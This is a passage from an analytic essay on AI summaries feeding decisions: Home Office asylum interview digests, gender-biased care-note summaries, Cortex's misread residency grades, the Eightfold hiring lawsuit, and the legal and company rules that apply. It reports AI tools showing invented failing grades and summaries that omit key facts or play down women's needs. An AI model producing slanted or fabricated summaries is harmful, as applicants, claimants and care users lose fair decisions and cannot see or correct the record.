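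The checkers recorded their results in Calibre, the Home Office's quality assurance system, which scores decisions from 1 to 5, with the top two scores counting as satisfactory. Tuckett's inspectors got their 54% from its data, but the Home Office's analysis for the same period gave 62%, and the inspectors could not reconcile the two. Senior caseworkers also recheck the technical specialists' work, and they rated it satisfactory in only 38% of rechecks on decisions. These figures cover a later period than the pilots, but they make it harder to treat similar scores in two small groups as proof of similar quality.

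Even a reliable checker might not connect a mistake to the digest. If a decision letter omits the warrant from the invented interview, the checker can see that the decision is poor, but can't tell from the letter whether the caseworker overlooked the warrant in the transcript or skimmed that part because the digest hadn't mentioned it.

The Home Office also compared claim outcomes to see whether the tool affected some groups more than others. It found no significant difference for the most common nationality and acknowledged that the numbers were too small to test every characteristic. The evaluation gives no breakdown of the faulty summaries by nationality or language, so it would not show a higher error rate among, for example, claimants who spoke through an interpreter.

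The Home Office interviewed 11 users, and none felt that the digest had influenced their decisions or could do so. Users' own reports are weak evidence about over-reliance, as the experiment with biased hiring recommendations showed.

The Home Office acknowledged several of these limits. It said that the pilots were small and the two units were not representative, and it recommended fixing any limitations before a full rollout and evaluating the tool again afterwards. The pilots are reasonable evidence that digests approved by a specialist save time and cause no dramatic fall in quality, but they provide little evidence about digests that no specialist has read.

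### Reading everything in less time

Ministers' main answer to these concerns is that the digest does not replace the material it summarises. Alex Norris, the minister responsible, told Parliament in a written reply on 28 April 2026 that caseworkers must read all the evidence and case notes before they decide a claim (*Asylum*, Norris, 2026). He added that regular quality checks assess whether caseworkers have considered every document submitted in support of the claim.

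Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, finds this hard to reconcile with the time saving. The 23 minutes saved would otherwise be spent on the transcript, so in his view the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript.

That goes a little too far, because people read a long document faster when they already know its outline. Users still spent about 49 minutes on each review, so the average user had not stopped reading. Many caseworkers have also heard the claimant speak. In Tuckett's survey, 73% said their unit always or often used the "interview-decide" model, in which the interviewer also makes the decision. For them, the summary is partly a reminder, and their memory of the interview should limit its influence, as tasting the beef limited the label's influence on Levin and Gaeth's participants.

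Some caseworkers may still skim without it showing in an average, and their working conditions encourage skimming. Of the 252 caseworkers who answered Tuckett's survey, 84% said senior managers prioritised the quantity of their output and only 2% said quality. The Home Office raised productivity targets in July 2025, when no core unit was meeting its quality target. Staff turnover was 42% a year, and those who left had typically stayed about 11 months, so many claims go to people with little experience to help them question a confidently worded summary.

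Alsherif and Deen also point out that the rule, which requires caseworkers to read every document, doesn't require them to check the digest against the transcript. A caseworker can comply by reading the digest first, forming a view of the claimant, and then reading all 50 pages. Asch's students had trouble revising an impression they had already formed, even when they had only six words to combine.

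Staff also don't always follow rules about AI. Tuckett's inspectors found that staff had used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot inappropriately in interviews and decision letters, although the Home Office did not permit Copilot for this work. Managers told the inspectors they had dealt with the misuse.

### Routine use since April 2026

The tool is now in routine use, though it was introduced later than planned and ministers' accounts of when conflict. When Tuckett's inspectors surveyed 252 caseworkers in July 2025, only six had used it, compared with 95 who had used the policy search tool. According to the Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), the Home Office had planned to introduce it in January 2026. On 20 April, Norris told Parliament that it had not yet done so. On 28 April, he said in one answer that the tool had become operational on 27 April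 and in another that it was "not yet fully operational".

The Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation that campaigns against the tools, investigated them for six months with the help of two members of Parliament. Its October 2026 report, *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, found that the Home Office had given the summarisation tool to all asylum caseworkers from April. The group also writes that the Home Office uses the tools in every asylum decision. This is a stronger claim, because a caseworker may have a tool and not use it.

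The most important safeguard in the pilots was that specialists read every digest before use. This stopped with the rollout. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that specialists sampled 203 digests between April and July. The table compares these checks with the earlier ones, using Illingworth's account of how the new marking form works.

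| | Pilots, 2024 | Live use, April to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Digests checked | All, before use | A sample of 203 |
| Grounds for failing | Inaccurate or missing information | Not useful for getting to know the case, or a consistency score of 2 or below |
| Share that failed | 9% | 22% at first review, 15% after a second |

The 22% represents 45 of the 203 digests. In Illingworth's figures, another 139 passed the first review, which leaves 19 unaccounted for. Specialists gave a second review to 56 digests that had failed or raised a concern, and 30 of these failed again, which is 15% of the whole sample.

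The Open Rights Group concludes that the error rate is higher than in the pilots, which is likely, but the comparison is rough. If the 203 were a random sample, the 15% has a margin of error of about 5 points either way, so the true rate could be close to the pilots' 9%. The grounds for failing also changed. One of the five criteria on the new form is relevance, which covers whether the digest left out the most important facts. Specialists score it, but a low score can't make a digest fail. The digest that omitted the warrant would probably pass, since it is consistent with the transcript and gives a useful outline. In the pilots, missing information was a reason to withdraw a digest, so the true difference could be larger than the gap between 9% and 15%.

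If the sample is representative, about one claimant in seven has a summary that the Home Office's own specialists would reject. No caseworker in the pilots worked from such a summary, so the evaluation's finding about decision quality does not apply to the tool as caseworkers now use it.

The Open Rights Group estimates that the specialists checked 0.3% of digests. It assumed about 70,000 digests over the four months, based on the average number of cases the Home Office handles in a month. The Home Office has not published the real number, which may be lower because an ongoing case may not need a new digest every month. With 20,000 digests, the share would still be only 1%.

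Illingworth found that the dedicated inbox where caseworkers can report a bad digest received seven reports in four months. If even a tenth of the digests were faulty, caseworkers must have noticed very few of the faults or reported very few of those they noticed. Appeals aren't much of a check either. Tuckett reports that after a change of computer system, the Home Office could no longer send casework units data on appeal outcomes, so a unit would struggle to learn that a judge had found a fact its caseworkers had missed.

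It is also unclear whether the tool has sped up the service. The Open Rights Group calculated that the monthly number of initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29%. These figures don't show that the tool slowed the service, because the backlog had already shrunk to below 50,000 by November 2025, which left fewer claims to decide, and staffing or policy may have changed too. But such changes could easily hide a saving of 23 minutes in a process that takes months.

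### What claimants know, and whether the tool is lawful

The Home Office does not tell claimants that an AI has summarised their interview. Norris told Parliament in April 2026 that the department gives them no details of its processes or tools, and that AI had not changed this. The claimant is the person most likely to notice that the warrant is missing from the summary. Illingworth notes that claimants can correct the record of their interview but cannot see the summary made from it.

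In March 2026, the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson gave the Open Rights Group a legal opinion on both tools (Cloisters, *Home Office use of AI in asylum decisions may be unlawful*). They concluded that aspects of the current use are likely to be unlawful, including the failure to tell applicants about it. According to the Electronic Immigration Network, they stress that both tools create new text for the caseworker instead of indexing the existing text. A tool that only pointed to passages could also send a caseworker to the wrong ones, but the caseworker would at least read the claimant's own words.

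The opinion also raises data protection law, because applicants have no opportunity to correct an inaccurate summary of their personal data. It further raises public bodies' duty to consider how their policies affect equality. The Home Office says it has completed equality assessments that show it complied with this duty. Alsherif and Deen reply that it has not published them, so outsiders can't judge whether they are adequate.

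A campaign group commissioned the opinion, which is an argument and not a court ruling. The Open Rights Group says the opinion could help applicants challenge decisions that involved the tools. Applicants will find this hard if they don't know that a caseworker used an AI summary.

The Home Office's use of the AI Playbook, the government's guide to using AI, is also disputed. When a member of Parliament asked whether the department had used it, Norris answered that the department follows government guidance but that the pilots predated the Playbook. The pilots did end in 2024, before the Playbook was published in February 2025. But neither tool had been fully rolled out by then, so the timing did not prevent the Home Office from applying the Playbook to the rollout.

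Outsiders still lack much of the information needed to settle these arguments. The Home Office has refused to release the prompt that specifies what the model should include. In June 2026 the Information Commissioner, who enforces freedom of information law, ruled in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* that the department could also withhold requested information about the evaluation of the pilots. The Commissioner accepted that the material concerned policy formulation and included information that others had given in confidence.

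An independent inspection may follow. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) says the Chief Inspector asked the Open Rights Group for more information while choosing topics for the next year's inspections, though the inspectorate would not confirm that the tools were among them. The Home Office replied that trained caseworkers make the decisions and cannot use the tools in isolation, and that it had committed to publishing updated evaluations. A useful evaluation would randomly give some caseworkers the digest and others only the transcript, without first removing the faulty digests. Reviewers would then compare each decision with the transcript.

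### The same care notes for a man and a woman

Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics (LSE) has run a controlled comparison of care record summaries, which the asylum tool's evaluation lacked. The comparison covered only the wording of the summaries. Rickman took the records of 617 older people from a London council and made versions that differed only in the person's gender. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025), four models summarised both versions. Two were from 2024, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, and two were from 2019 and served as benchmarks, Meta's BART and Google's T5. Rickman compared the summaries on sentiment, themes and how often particular words appeared. According to LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care*, this was the first study to measure gender bias in LLM case notes made from real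 care records.

Gemma showed the largest gender differences. In its summaries of men, it used more direct language and more words for serious health problems, and it played down women's needs more often than men's. BART and T5 showed smaller differences, and Llama 3 showed none on any measure.

eWeek's *Study* quotes a pair of digests in which Gemma described a man as having "a complex medical history" and a woman with the same abilities as "living in a townhouse". Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women's health care* gives another pair, based on notes about an 84-year-old. The male version mentioned a complex medical history and poor mobility, while the female version described her as independent despite her limitations. The first pair differs by omission and emphasis, since the woman's digest mentions a townhouse where the man's mentions his medical history. The second is closer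 to framing, since a person can have poor mobility and still be independent in some respects.

Gemma's bias in care notes is directional, unlike the symmetric instability that Nghiem's team found in résumé digests. A council could therefore detect it by comparing averages across male and female versions of the same notes. Comparing its real male and female clients would not be enough, since they may differ in health.

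Llama 3 summarised these records without a measurable gender gap, so the gap in Gemma's summaries is not an unavoidable result of using an LLM for this work. This doesn't show that Llama 3's summaries were accurate, because a model that played down everyone's needs equally would also show no gap. However, a Llama model's summaries of résumés did change with the name.

Google responded that Gemma was already in its third generation. A newer version may well be fairer, but researchers would have to test it to know.

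### How wording could affect care

Digital Health's *AI used by local authorities may introduce gender bias in care* (2025) reports that English councils already use LLMs to support social workers. Rickman's tests do not show that the councils use Gemma, and a commercial product may run on a different model with a different prompt. He also measured no decisions, so the study can't show that a woman received less care because of a summary.

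When a council's decision about care depends on a count of difficulties, softer wording in a summary can decide the result even if it would barely change a reader's overall impression. In England, whether an adult qualifies for support depends partly on whether an illness or disability leaves them unable to achieve at least two everyday outcomes, such as washing, dressing or using local services. Suppose the notes show that someone can't wash without help and can't get to the shops alone. A summary that mentions help with washing and poor mobility points a social worker to both difficulties. If it instead describes the person as independent despite some limitations, the social worker has no prompt to look into either.

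A social worker who visits can see that the person struggles to stand, so the summary should have less influence on the social worker's judgment. A manager who approves the budget or decides whose visit is most urgent may have only the notes. If those notes understate a woman's needs, the manager could also delay the visit that would correct the mistake.

The asylum tool leaves the transcript intact, so a lawyer or judge can return to the claimant's words, but when an LLM writes a care note, the note becomes part of the file. The next social worker reads it as a colleague's observation, and the next digest draws on it. If the first note wrongly calls a woman independent and nobody keeps a fuller record of the conversation, checking later digests against the file will make the error look correct.

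## Errors applicants cannot see: residency grades and the Eightfold lawsuit

After medical school, new doctors in the United States train for several years in paid hospital posts called residencies. They apply through the Electronic Residency Application Service (ERAS), which the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) runs. In July 2025 the AAMC began offering every programme that recruits through ERAS free use of Cortex, application-review software made by Thalamus. That autumn, Cortex showed some reviewers grades that the applicants had never received.

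Applicants couldn't see Cortex's version of their grades, just as asylum claimants can't see the summary of their interview. A grade on a screen is a very short summary of a transcript, and its errors are easier to study because it either matches the transcript or doesn't. Two careful people can disagree about whether a summary's framing or emphasis is wrong.

### How Cortex turned transcripts into percentiles

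Residency programmes look closely at clerkships, the supervised placements in which medical students learn surgery, paediatrics and other fields. Medical schools grade them on more than 40 different scales. According to Thalamus' *A Community Update on Cortex Transcript Normalization* (2025), about 5% of students get "honors" at the strictest schools and 99.9% at the most generous, while pass/fail schools don't award it. The first part of the national licensing exam also became pass/fail in 2022, so reviewers have one fewer score for comparing applicants from different schools.

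Thalamus' *Methodology for creation and processing of a novel Transcript Normalization Tool* (2025) describes how Cortex makes the grades comparable. Cortex takes the text directly from the transcript PDF if it can, and if the PDF is a scan, an LLM reads the image. An LLM then finds the grades for up to seven core clerkships. Beside each grade, Cortex displays a percentile that ranks the applicant against other ERAS applicants from the same school who took the clerkship in the same term or year. The document names the model as "GPT-5o-mini", which does not exist. A later update mentions GPT-5-mini, presumably the model Thalamus meant.

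Percentile = (% of students with a lower grade) + ½ × (% of students with the same grade)

If 20% of a class failed and 80% passed, those who failed are at the 10th percentile and those who passed are at the 60th. But the same document defines the percentile as the share of students with "the same grade or lower", which would put everyone who passed at 100. A reviewer who uses that definition will think that 40% of the class did better than a student at 60, when nobody did.

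One misread grade also changes other students' percentiles. Suppose eight students passed and two failed in a group of ten, the smallest group for which Cortex displays a distribution. If Cortex misreads one pass as a fail, that student drops from the 60th percentile to the 15th. The other seven who passed rise from the 60th to the 65th, and the two who actually failed rise from the 10th to the 15th.

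When the text extracted from a transcript is too short, Cortex displays a "View Transcript" link instead of a grade. This catches pages the model could hardly read, but not a full page of text with one wrong grade. Thalamus also had people check samples of the results. It warns that transcripts from foreign medical schools are more likely to be handwritten, blurred or scanned upside down, which can cause errors. Its published accuracy figure doesn't separate foreign graduates from American ones, so readers can't tell whether the error rate was higher for foreign graduates.

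### The errors of autumn 2025

Programmes began reviewing applications on 24 September 2025. Thalamus published its first public response, *Cortex Core Clerkship Grades and Transcript Normalization* (2025), on 6 October. The company acknowledged "a small number of reports" of wrong grades over the previous week, and said it had corrected each error as soon as it was confirmed.

The fullest outside account comes from medicalthrow, an anonymous applicant on the forum Hacker News, in *GPT-5o-mini hallucinates medical residency applicant grades*. Medicalthrow wrote that programmes had noticed the mismatches and that Cortex had often shown failing grades that the schools had not given. Nobody has confirmed this, and Thalamus did not say in its statements whether the errors mostly helped or hurt applicants.

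On 16 October Thalamus said the errors came from transcripts with poor image quality or the wrong orientation. It attributed them to "OCR reading variances" (OCR, or optical character recognition, converts images of text into machine-readable text) and denied that they were AI hallucinations. That distinction is hard to maintain because an LLM did the character recognition on scanned transcripts, and Thalamus warns in its own methodology document that such models can "fabricate structure from ambiguous transcript data".

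To correct the errors, Thalamus ran each affected transcript through three OpenAI models. It also began extracting grades from the dean's letter, a separate evaluation that each medical school sends. It compared both sources with a validation set of about 20,000 grades and displayed whichever was more accurate. Thalamus says this raised accuracy above 99.3%. It gave no figure for accuracy before the correction, saying only that this season was consistent with earlier ones.

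An accuracy of 99.3% leaves 0.7% of grades wrong. If an applicant has seven grades and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is:

1 − 0.993⁷ ≈ 4.8%

If each grade had a 99.3% chance of being correct and errors were independent, about 48 in every 1,000 applicants with seven grades would have at least one wrong. Errors probably cluster, because one bad scan can spoil several grades. If every affected applicant had all seven grades wrong, only 7 in 1,000 would be affected. Thalamus puts accuracy above 99.3%, so the true number may be lower than either figure.

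Thalamus also reported that only ten of more than 4,000 customer enquiries concerned a real inaccuracy. Customers contact a software company for many reasons, so this proportion isn't an error rate. At an error rate of 0.7%, the validation set alone would contain about 140 wrong grades, so many more errors could have gone unreported.

### When nobody opens the transcript

Thalamus's main reassurance was that, in every reported case, faculty had identified the right grade from the official documents. This is to be expected, because a reviewer will usually report a wrong grade only after comparing it with the transcript.

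Suppose Cortex showed programmes 100 wrong grades, and reviewers compared ten of them with the transcript. Thalamus would receive ten reports, all of errors that faculty had caught. It would have the same figures if Cortex had shown only ten wrong grades and reviewers had checked them all.

Thalamus has a better argument, based on its research into how programmes work. It says reviewers have to open the transcript or the dean's letter anyway to see how applicants did in sub-internships, which are advanced placements that the seven core grades don't cover. A reviewer with the document open may well notice that the surgery grade is different. But a reviewer with hundreds of applications may open documents only for applicants who look promising, and a false failing grade can exclude someone before their documents are opened.

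A failed clerkship is unusual, so a reviewer might look it up, which could explain why medicalthrow heard mainly about false fails. Few people would question a "high pass" that should have been "honors". This error harms an applicant less, but it is much more likely to go uncorrected before the decision.

Cortex can't filter, sort or reject applicants by the extracted grades, but a person can still reject someone over a misread grade. *AI Transforms Otolaryngology* (Ahmed, Krane and colleagues, 2026) describes how programmes build their own scorecards in Cortex and have several reviewers rate each applicant. If two reviewers see the same wrong grade and both give the applicant a low rating, their agreement will seem to confirm that rating.

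Only about 10% of programmes had evaluated and selected applicants with Cortex by mid-October, which limited the possible harm. But an applicant to 50 programmes would, on average, have applied to five of those using Cortex. Thalamus said there was no current evidence that the errors had affected interview offers. For the reported cases, it confirmed that programmes had relied on the official documents. To check the unreported cases, it would have to compare every grade Cortex had displayed with the transcript, then test whether applicants with a wrongly low grade received fewer interviews than similar applicants.

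Applicants could have found the errors far more easily, because most know their grades in subjects such as surgery. But Thalamus advised them not to contact programmes about their transcripts, and chose not to email all applicants because it "didn't want to create unnecessary panic or confusion". It briefed 190 medical school representatives on 14 October, and later apologised to those who would have liked wider communication. It also promised a portal where applicants and schools could see and confirm the extracted grades, starting with the season that opened in July 2026.

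Even an applicant who looked up whether Cortex used AI could have been confused. As of June 2026, a public Thalamus page listed Cortex as having no AI features in use, directly above entries for grade normalisation and a badge marking interest in an academic career. The AAMC says Cortex uses AI to read personal statements for this badge.

### Kistler v. Eightfold AI

American law lets job applicants see and dispute some reports about themselves, such as background checks. A lawsuit against Eightfold AI, a company that sells hiring software to large employers, is testing whether the same rights apply to AI scores. The plaintiffs, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, are Californians with backgrounds in science and technology. AI Law Wiki's *Kistler v Eightfold AI Inc* reports that both applied for jobs through Eightfold's platform in 2025 and never got an interview. They sued in a California state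 court on 20 January 2026, and AI CERTs reports that the case moved to federal court on 2 March.

The complaint alleges that Eightfold builds profiles of applicants from more than the information they submit. Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Tools Violate Federal Law* reports the allegation that the company scraped personal data on over a billion workers, though the court has not found the violation that the headline asserts. Eightfold's own LLM then allegedly scores each applicant from 0 to 5 on how likely they are to suit the job. According to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), the plaintiffs say that the system also attaches short evaluative labels, such as "team player" or "introvert", before any human looks at the application.

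The plaintiffs haven't yet had to prove any of this. Eightfold has denied scraping social media and says it works with data that candidates share or its customers provide. Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* quotes the complaint's phrase for the profiles, "hidden credit reports". The central grievance is that applicants could neither see nor correct them, and the complaint doesn't depend on showing that a score was wrong.

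### What a consumer report would require

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 covers more than credit. It defines a consumer report as information that a consumer reporting agency communicates about someone's character, reputation, personal characteristics or similar matters, for use in judging eligibility for things such as loans, insurance or a job. A consumer reporting agency is a business that regularly assembles or evaluates such information to supply these reports to others. ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs want the court to treat Eightfold's "Match Score" as a consumer report. The duties in the table would then apply.

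| Stage | Duty | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Before ordering a report | Tell the applicant in a separate document and get written permission | Employer |
| Before supplying the report | Get the employer's certification that it will follow these rules | Agency |
| While preparing the report | Use reasonable procedures to make it as accurate as possible | Agency |
| Before rejecting the applicant because of the report | Give the applicant a copy and a summary of their rights | Employer |
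| After the applicant disputes something | Investigate without charge, usually within 30 days, and correct or delete what is wrong or unverifiable | Agency |

The copy matters most for people like the Cortex applicants, because it arrives before the decision is final, whether or not they suspect an error. But the Act doesn't expressly require an employer to keep a job open until the investigation ends, so an applicant can win the dispute after someone else has started work. Applicants can also ask an agency for their file at any time, but the agency doesn't have to include "risk scores or predictors". Eightfold might use that exception to withhold its scores even if it lost the main argument.

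Bloomberg Government explains that these duties can apply whenever information from a consumer report influences a hiring decision, whether a recruiter or a model makes the decision. Employers' usual assurance that a human decides would therefore not be a defence.

The plaintiffs also sue under a California law on investigative reports and the state's unfair competition law. According to FindLaw, they want the court to rule that Eightfold's conduct is unlawful and order the company to stop it. Damages could matter more to Eightfold, because the FCRA allows $100 to $1,000 per person for wilful violations, without proof of loss. At those rates, a class of one million applicants could claim at least $100 million.

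### Eightfold's defence, and where the case stands

Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case in April 2026. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), the company argues that the FCRA doesn't cover software that analyses information people provide for an employer's internal use. On this view, Eightfold sells a tool, and the employer assembles and evaluates the information, as it would with a spreadsheet.

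A 2019 ruling by the federal appeals court that covers California gives this argument some support. In *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association*, a couple had trouble refinancing their home after software from the mortgage company Fannie Mae wrongly reported a past foreclosure. The court held that Fannie Mae was not a consumer reporting agency, because it only licensed the software to lenders, who used it to evaluate borrowers.

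Eightfold's case may differ from Fannie Mae's on the facts. Lenders gave Fannie Mae's software credit reports from recognised agencies, which already had to let consumers dispute mistakes. If Eightfold adds its own data on a billion workers, employers receive information that they never had and that no other agency has to correct. If its software uses only the application and the employer's own records, the two cases are much more alike. The source of the data, which is disputed, may therefore matter more than how the scoring works.

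The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sided with applicants on this question, in general terms, in a 2024 circular issued before either plaintiff applied. The Trump administration withdrew the circular in May 2025, according to FindLaw. The statute did not change, but the plaintiffs can no longer cite the circular as the agency's current view.

The court seems not to have settled the question yet. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still described it as open on 1 October 2026. Even a ruling against dismissal would mean only that the allegations, if true, could amount to a violation.

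Mills contrasts the case with *Mobley v. Workday*, in which applicants accuse another hiring software company of discrimination by race, age and disability. In June 2026 a federal judge allowed most of the claims before her to proceed. Discrimination law helps when a system disadvantages a group. It offers little to an applicant whose surgery grade the software misread, or who received one of the symmetrically unstable summaries that Nghiem's team found, because neither is harmed as a member of a group. The FCRA gives each person rights regardless of how the system treated others.

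New York City has a rule that falls between the two. Employers must commission yearly bias audits of their hiring tools and give candidates ten business days' notice before using one. Mills reports that the city began issuing real fines in 2026, after a state audit found its enforcement ineffective. But candidates learn only that a tool exists, and employers don't have to give them a copy of what the tool produced about them.

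### Whether a prose digest could be a consumer report

The statute's definition covers "any written, oral, or other communication of any information", so it doesn't require a numerical score. A paragraph on someone's work history, references and manner bears on character and reputation at least as directly as a score does. Choosing five facts out of fifty and putting them in order is also assembling information in the ordinary sense. If an outside company runs the assistant, adds facts from the web and sells the result to employers, its summaries look much like the reports that background-check companies have long written.

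The case against applying the FCRA is strongest when an employer runs the assistant on its own file. A recruiter who has a chatbot summarise an interview is making notes, and the FCRA has never required employers to show applicants their notes. A vendor that only hosts the software can cite the Fannie Mae case. Applicants also supply their résumés for employers to assess.

Under present law, the second argument seems stronger for a digest made only from what the applicant and the employer put in the file. That leaves a large gap, because a tool can misreport a file without adding anything to it, as Cortex did when it displayed false grades using only official documents.

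### European law and documents that prepare a decision

The European Union's AI Act lists hiring as a high-risk use of AI, including systems that analyse and filter applications or evaluate candidates. The list also covers admission to education and the examination of asylum claims, though not in Britain, which has left the EU. A company that sells a high-risk system must manage its risks, test its accuracy, keep records and design it so that people can oversee it. An employer that uses one must tell applicants. Anyone seriously harmed by the resulting decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role.

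These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has since amended the Act, and they now start on 2 December 2027 for hiring and the other uses on the list.

Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The system must also fit one of four descriptions, which include performing a narrow procedural task and performing "a preparatory task to an assessment". The company that makes the system judges whether it qualifies, without involving applicants, and must document its reasons.

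The makers of a digest tool can cite Recital 53, one of the Act's introductory notes, which includes indexing, searching, text processing and translating the original documents among its examples of preparatory tasks. A translation, like a digest, can shift the tone of a reference, and the legislators accepted that risk. A digest seems at least as limited a task as translation if it reports facts, suggests no outcome and is shown beside the original file.

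The same recital explains that preparatory tasks are exempt because their effect on the later assessment should be very low. The evidence on how digests affect readers doesn't support this in general. Digests raised applicants' scores in Nghiem's simulation, and upbeat summaries raised purchases in the San Diego study, although letting conference reviewers use an LLM hardly changed the average scores they gave. A company that relies on the exemption should therefore have to show how evaluators use its digests, rather than just call them preparatory.

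Cortex also exposes a weakness in the other exemption, for narrow procedural tasks. One of Recital 53's examples is turning unstructured data into structured data, which fairly describes taking grades from a PDF. The legislators assumed that such work carries little risk, but a false failing grade can end an application. Cortex itself doesn't have to comply with the Act, because it is an American product for American hospitals.

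The exemption does not apply to a listed system that profiles people, which is always high-risk. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, in particular to analyse or predict matters such as performance at work, reliability or interests.

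A sentence such as "a strong candidate overall" evaluates the applicant's likely performance, so a tool that writes one is hard to keep within the exemption. The same is true of the sentence on job fit in Nghiem's digests and of a badge for interest in an academic career. It is less clear whether a digest without a verdict qualifies. Choosing the four facts that matter most for a job requires some assessment of the applicant, and a court could call that profiling. A company could answer that the software selects relevant passages, as a search engine does, and leaves the evaluator to judge the applicant. That answer is more plausible for a tool that extracts the same items from every file than for one that chooses anew what to mention about each applicant.

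### The SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when a law authorises them or when the person explicitly consents. If the decision relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can have a human intervene, give their own view and contest the result.

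On 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice rejected an argument that companies supplying scores used to make, namely that they decide nothing. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked the bureau to disclose the data it held and delete allegedly wrong entries. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its general method of calculation, but kept the weights secret. It said that the lenders made the decisions.

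The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign a contract. Under a narrower reading, the applicant would have had nobody to ask, because the bureau that knew how the score was calculated would have made no decision, and the lender that made the decision could not explain the score. A recruiter who passes an AI summary to a hiring manager leaves an applicant in much the same position.

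The judgment's reasoning extends fairly easily to some AI summaries, because it depends on how the recipient uses the output, whether that output is words or a number. Suppose a hiring manager reads only the AI summary of an interview, as one of Surati's recruiters said usually happens. If the summary omits the candidate's best answer and the manager rejects the candidate for lacking a good one, the summary has determined the outcome as surely as a low score would have.

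There are also good reasons to limit the Court's judgment to scores. A lender can apply a cut-off to a probability without thinking, but someone has to weigh even a four-sentence digest, which is a human decision. The German court that referred the case had also found that a low score almost always led to refusal. Nobody has a comparable figure for digests in real hiring. Wilson's participants relied on the AI about as heavily as the Court described, but they saw a recommendation, not a summary.

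The *SCHUFA* judgment probably covers a digest that ends in a rating the employer's staff usually follow, but probably not a list of facts for a reader who then studies the file. In cases between these, the outcome depends on evidence the employer holds, such as records of how often evaluators opened the file and how often they departed from the digest. An applicant who wants to rely on the judgment would have to learn that a digest existed and then obtain those records.

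### The right to see and correct the record

In Europe, the GDPR lets people see the personal data that an organisation holds about them and have mistakes corrected, whatever the data is for. An employer's digest of an applicant is full of such data, so the applicant has a right to see it whether or not the rules on automated decisions apply.

The Court of Justice has also held that personal data can include other people's opinions. Peter Nowak, an Irish trainee accountant, failed an exam and asked for his script. In 2017 the Court ruled that both his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. This suggests that an AI assistant's judgment of an applicant is also the applicant's personal data. In 2014, however, the Court held that people seeking Dutch residence permits had a right to the facts about them in an official's internal note, and not to its legal analysis. Most AI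 summaries are more like the examiner's comments than the legal analysis, but an organisation that wants to withhold one will cite the Dutch case.

Correction is easiest for a fact like a surgery grade. The Court made clear in Nowak's case that a candidate can't use the right to correction to replace wrong exam answers with better ones. Disagreeing with a judgment like "a strong candidate overall" doesn't make it inaccurate either. Applicants can sometimes challenge omissions too. The GDPR lets people have incomplete data completed, including by adding their own statement, but only as far as the purpose of the data requires. The FCRA also lets applicants dispute completeness and, if the investigation doesn't resolve the dispute, add a short statement to the file.

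If a digest of the invented hospital manager's file left out the strong reference, which would be relevant to any employer, the manager would have a reasonable case under either law for putting it back. But an organisation has a month, sometimes longer, to answer a GDPR request, and it may have filled the post by then. Sending the manager a copy of the digest before the decision, as the FCRA requires for consumer reports, would solve this problem.

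People who checked their own digests would mostly report the errors that hurt them. If the digest omitted the cancelled project, the manager would have no reason to mention it. Applicants' corrections would fix most of the unfair omissions, but the employer's staff would still have to compare digests with files to find the flattering ones.

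## Rules for an assistant whose summary feeds an evaluation

A person who gets a copy of a summary about them can correct it only after the assistant has written it, but developers can act earlier because they train their models to follow written principles. Anthropic trains its Claude models on what it calls a constitution, and OpenAI has a similar document called the Model Spec. Neither company has published a section on summarizing people, but several of their general rules apply.

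### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid their models to mislead people with true statements. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) says Claude should never create a false impression in the user's mind, including through "technically true statements, deceptive framing, selective emphasis". OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) bars a model from steering users towards its own agenda, including through "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". A separate OpenAI rule against lying covers deliberately withholding information that "would materially change the user's understanding of the truth". An assistant that hid the hospital manager's cancelled project to get the manager an interview would break both companies' rules.

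Most slanted summaries are probably not meant to mislead. Nobody has shown that Gemma was trying to make women look healthier when it played down their needs. Yet both companies define dishonesty by intent. Askell and Carlsmith describe deception as an attempt to create false beliefs, and OpenAI's rule on omission applies to deliberate withholding. OpenAI also tells its models to avoid mistakes that would compromise later actions, which covers accidents. But that rule is about false claims and faulty reasoning, and a summary that omits the cancelled project may contain neither.

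Part of the same rule could even cause an unfair omission, because OpenAI wants a model to leave out inessential details it is uncertain about. Suppose a smudge on the scanned reference makes it hard to tell whether the manager needed close supervision "in the first year" or "in the final year". A model that treats the timing as inessential would report only that the manager needed close supervision.

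In both documents, the person being evaluated has a weaker position than the evaluator. Askell and Carlsmith distinguish principals, whose instructions Claude should follow, from people whose interests merely count. A job applicant is in the second group when a recruiter asks for the summary. They compare Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect others, and they list summaries among the things Claude should not make deceptive or harmful. This gives the applicant limited protection, because an accurate summary of a weak application also harms the applicant. OpenAI's rule against lying specifically protects third parties, but a user or developer can override it with an explicit instruction.

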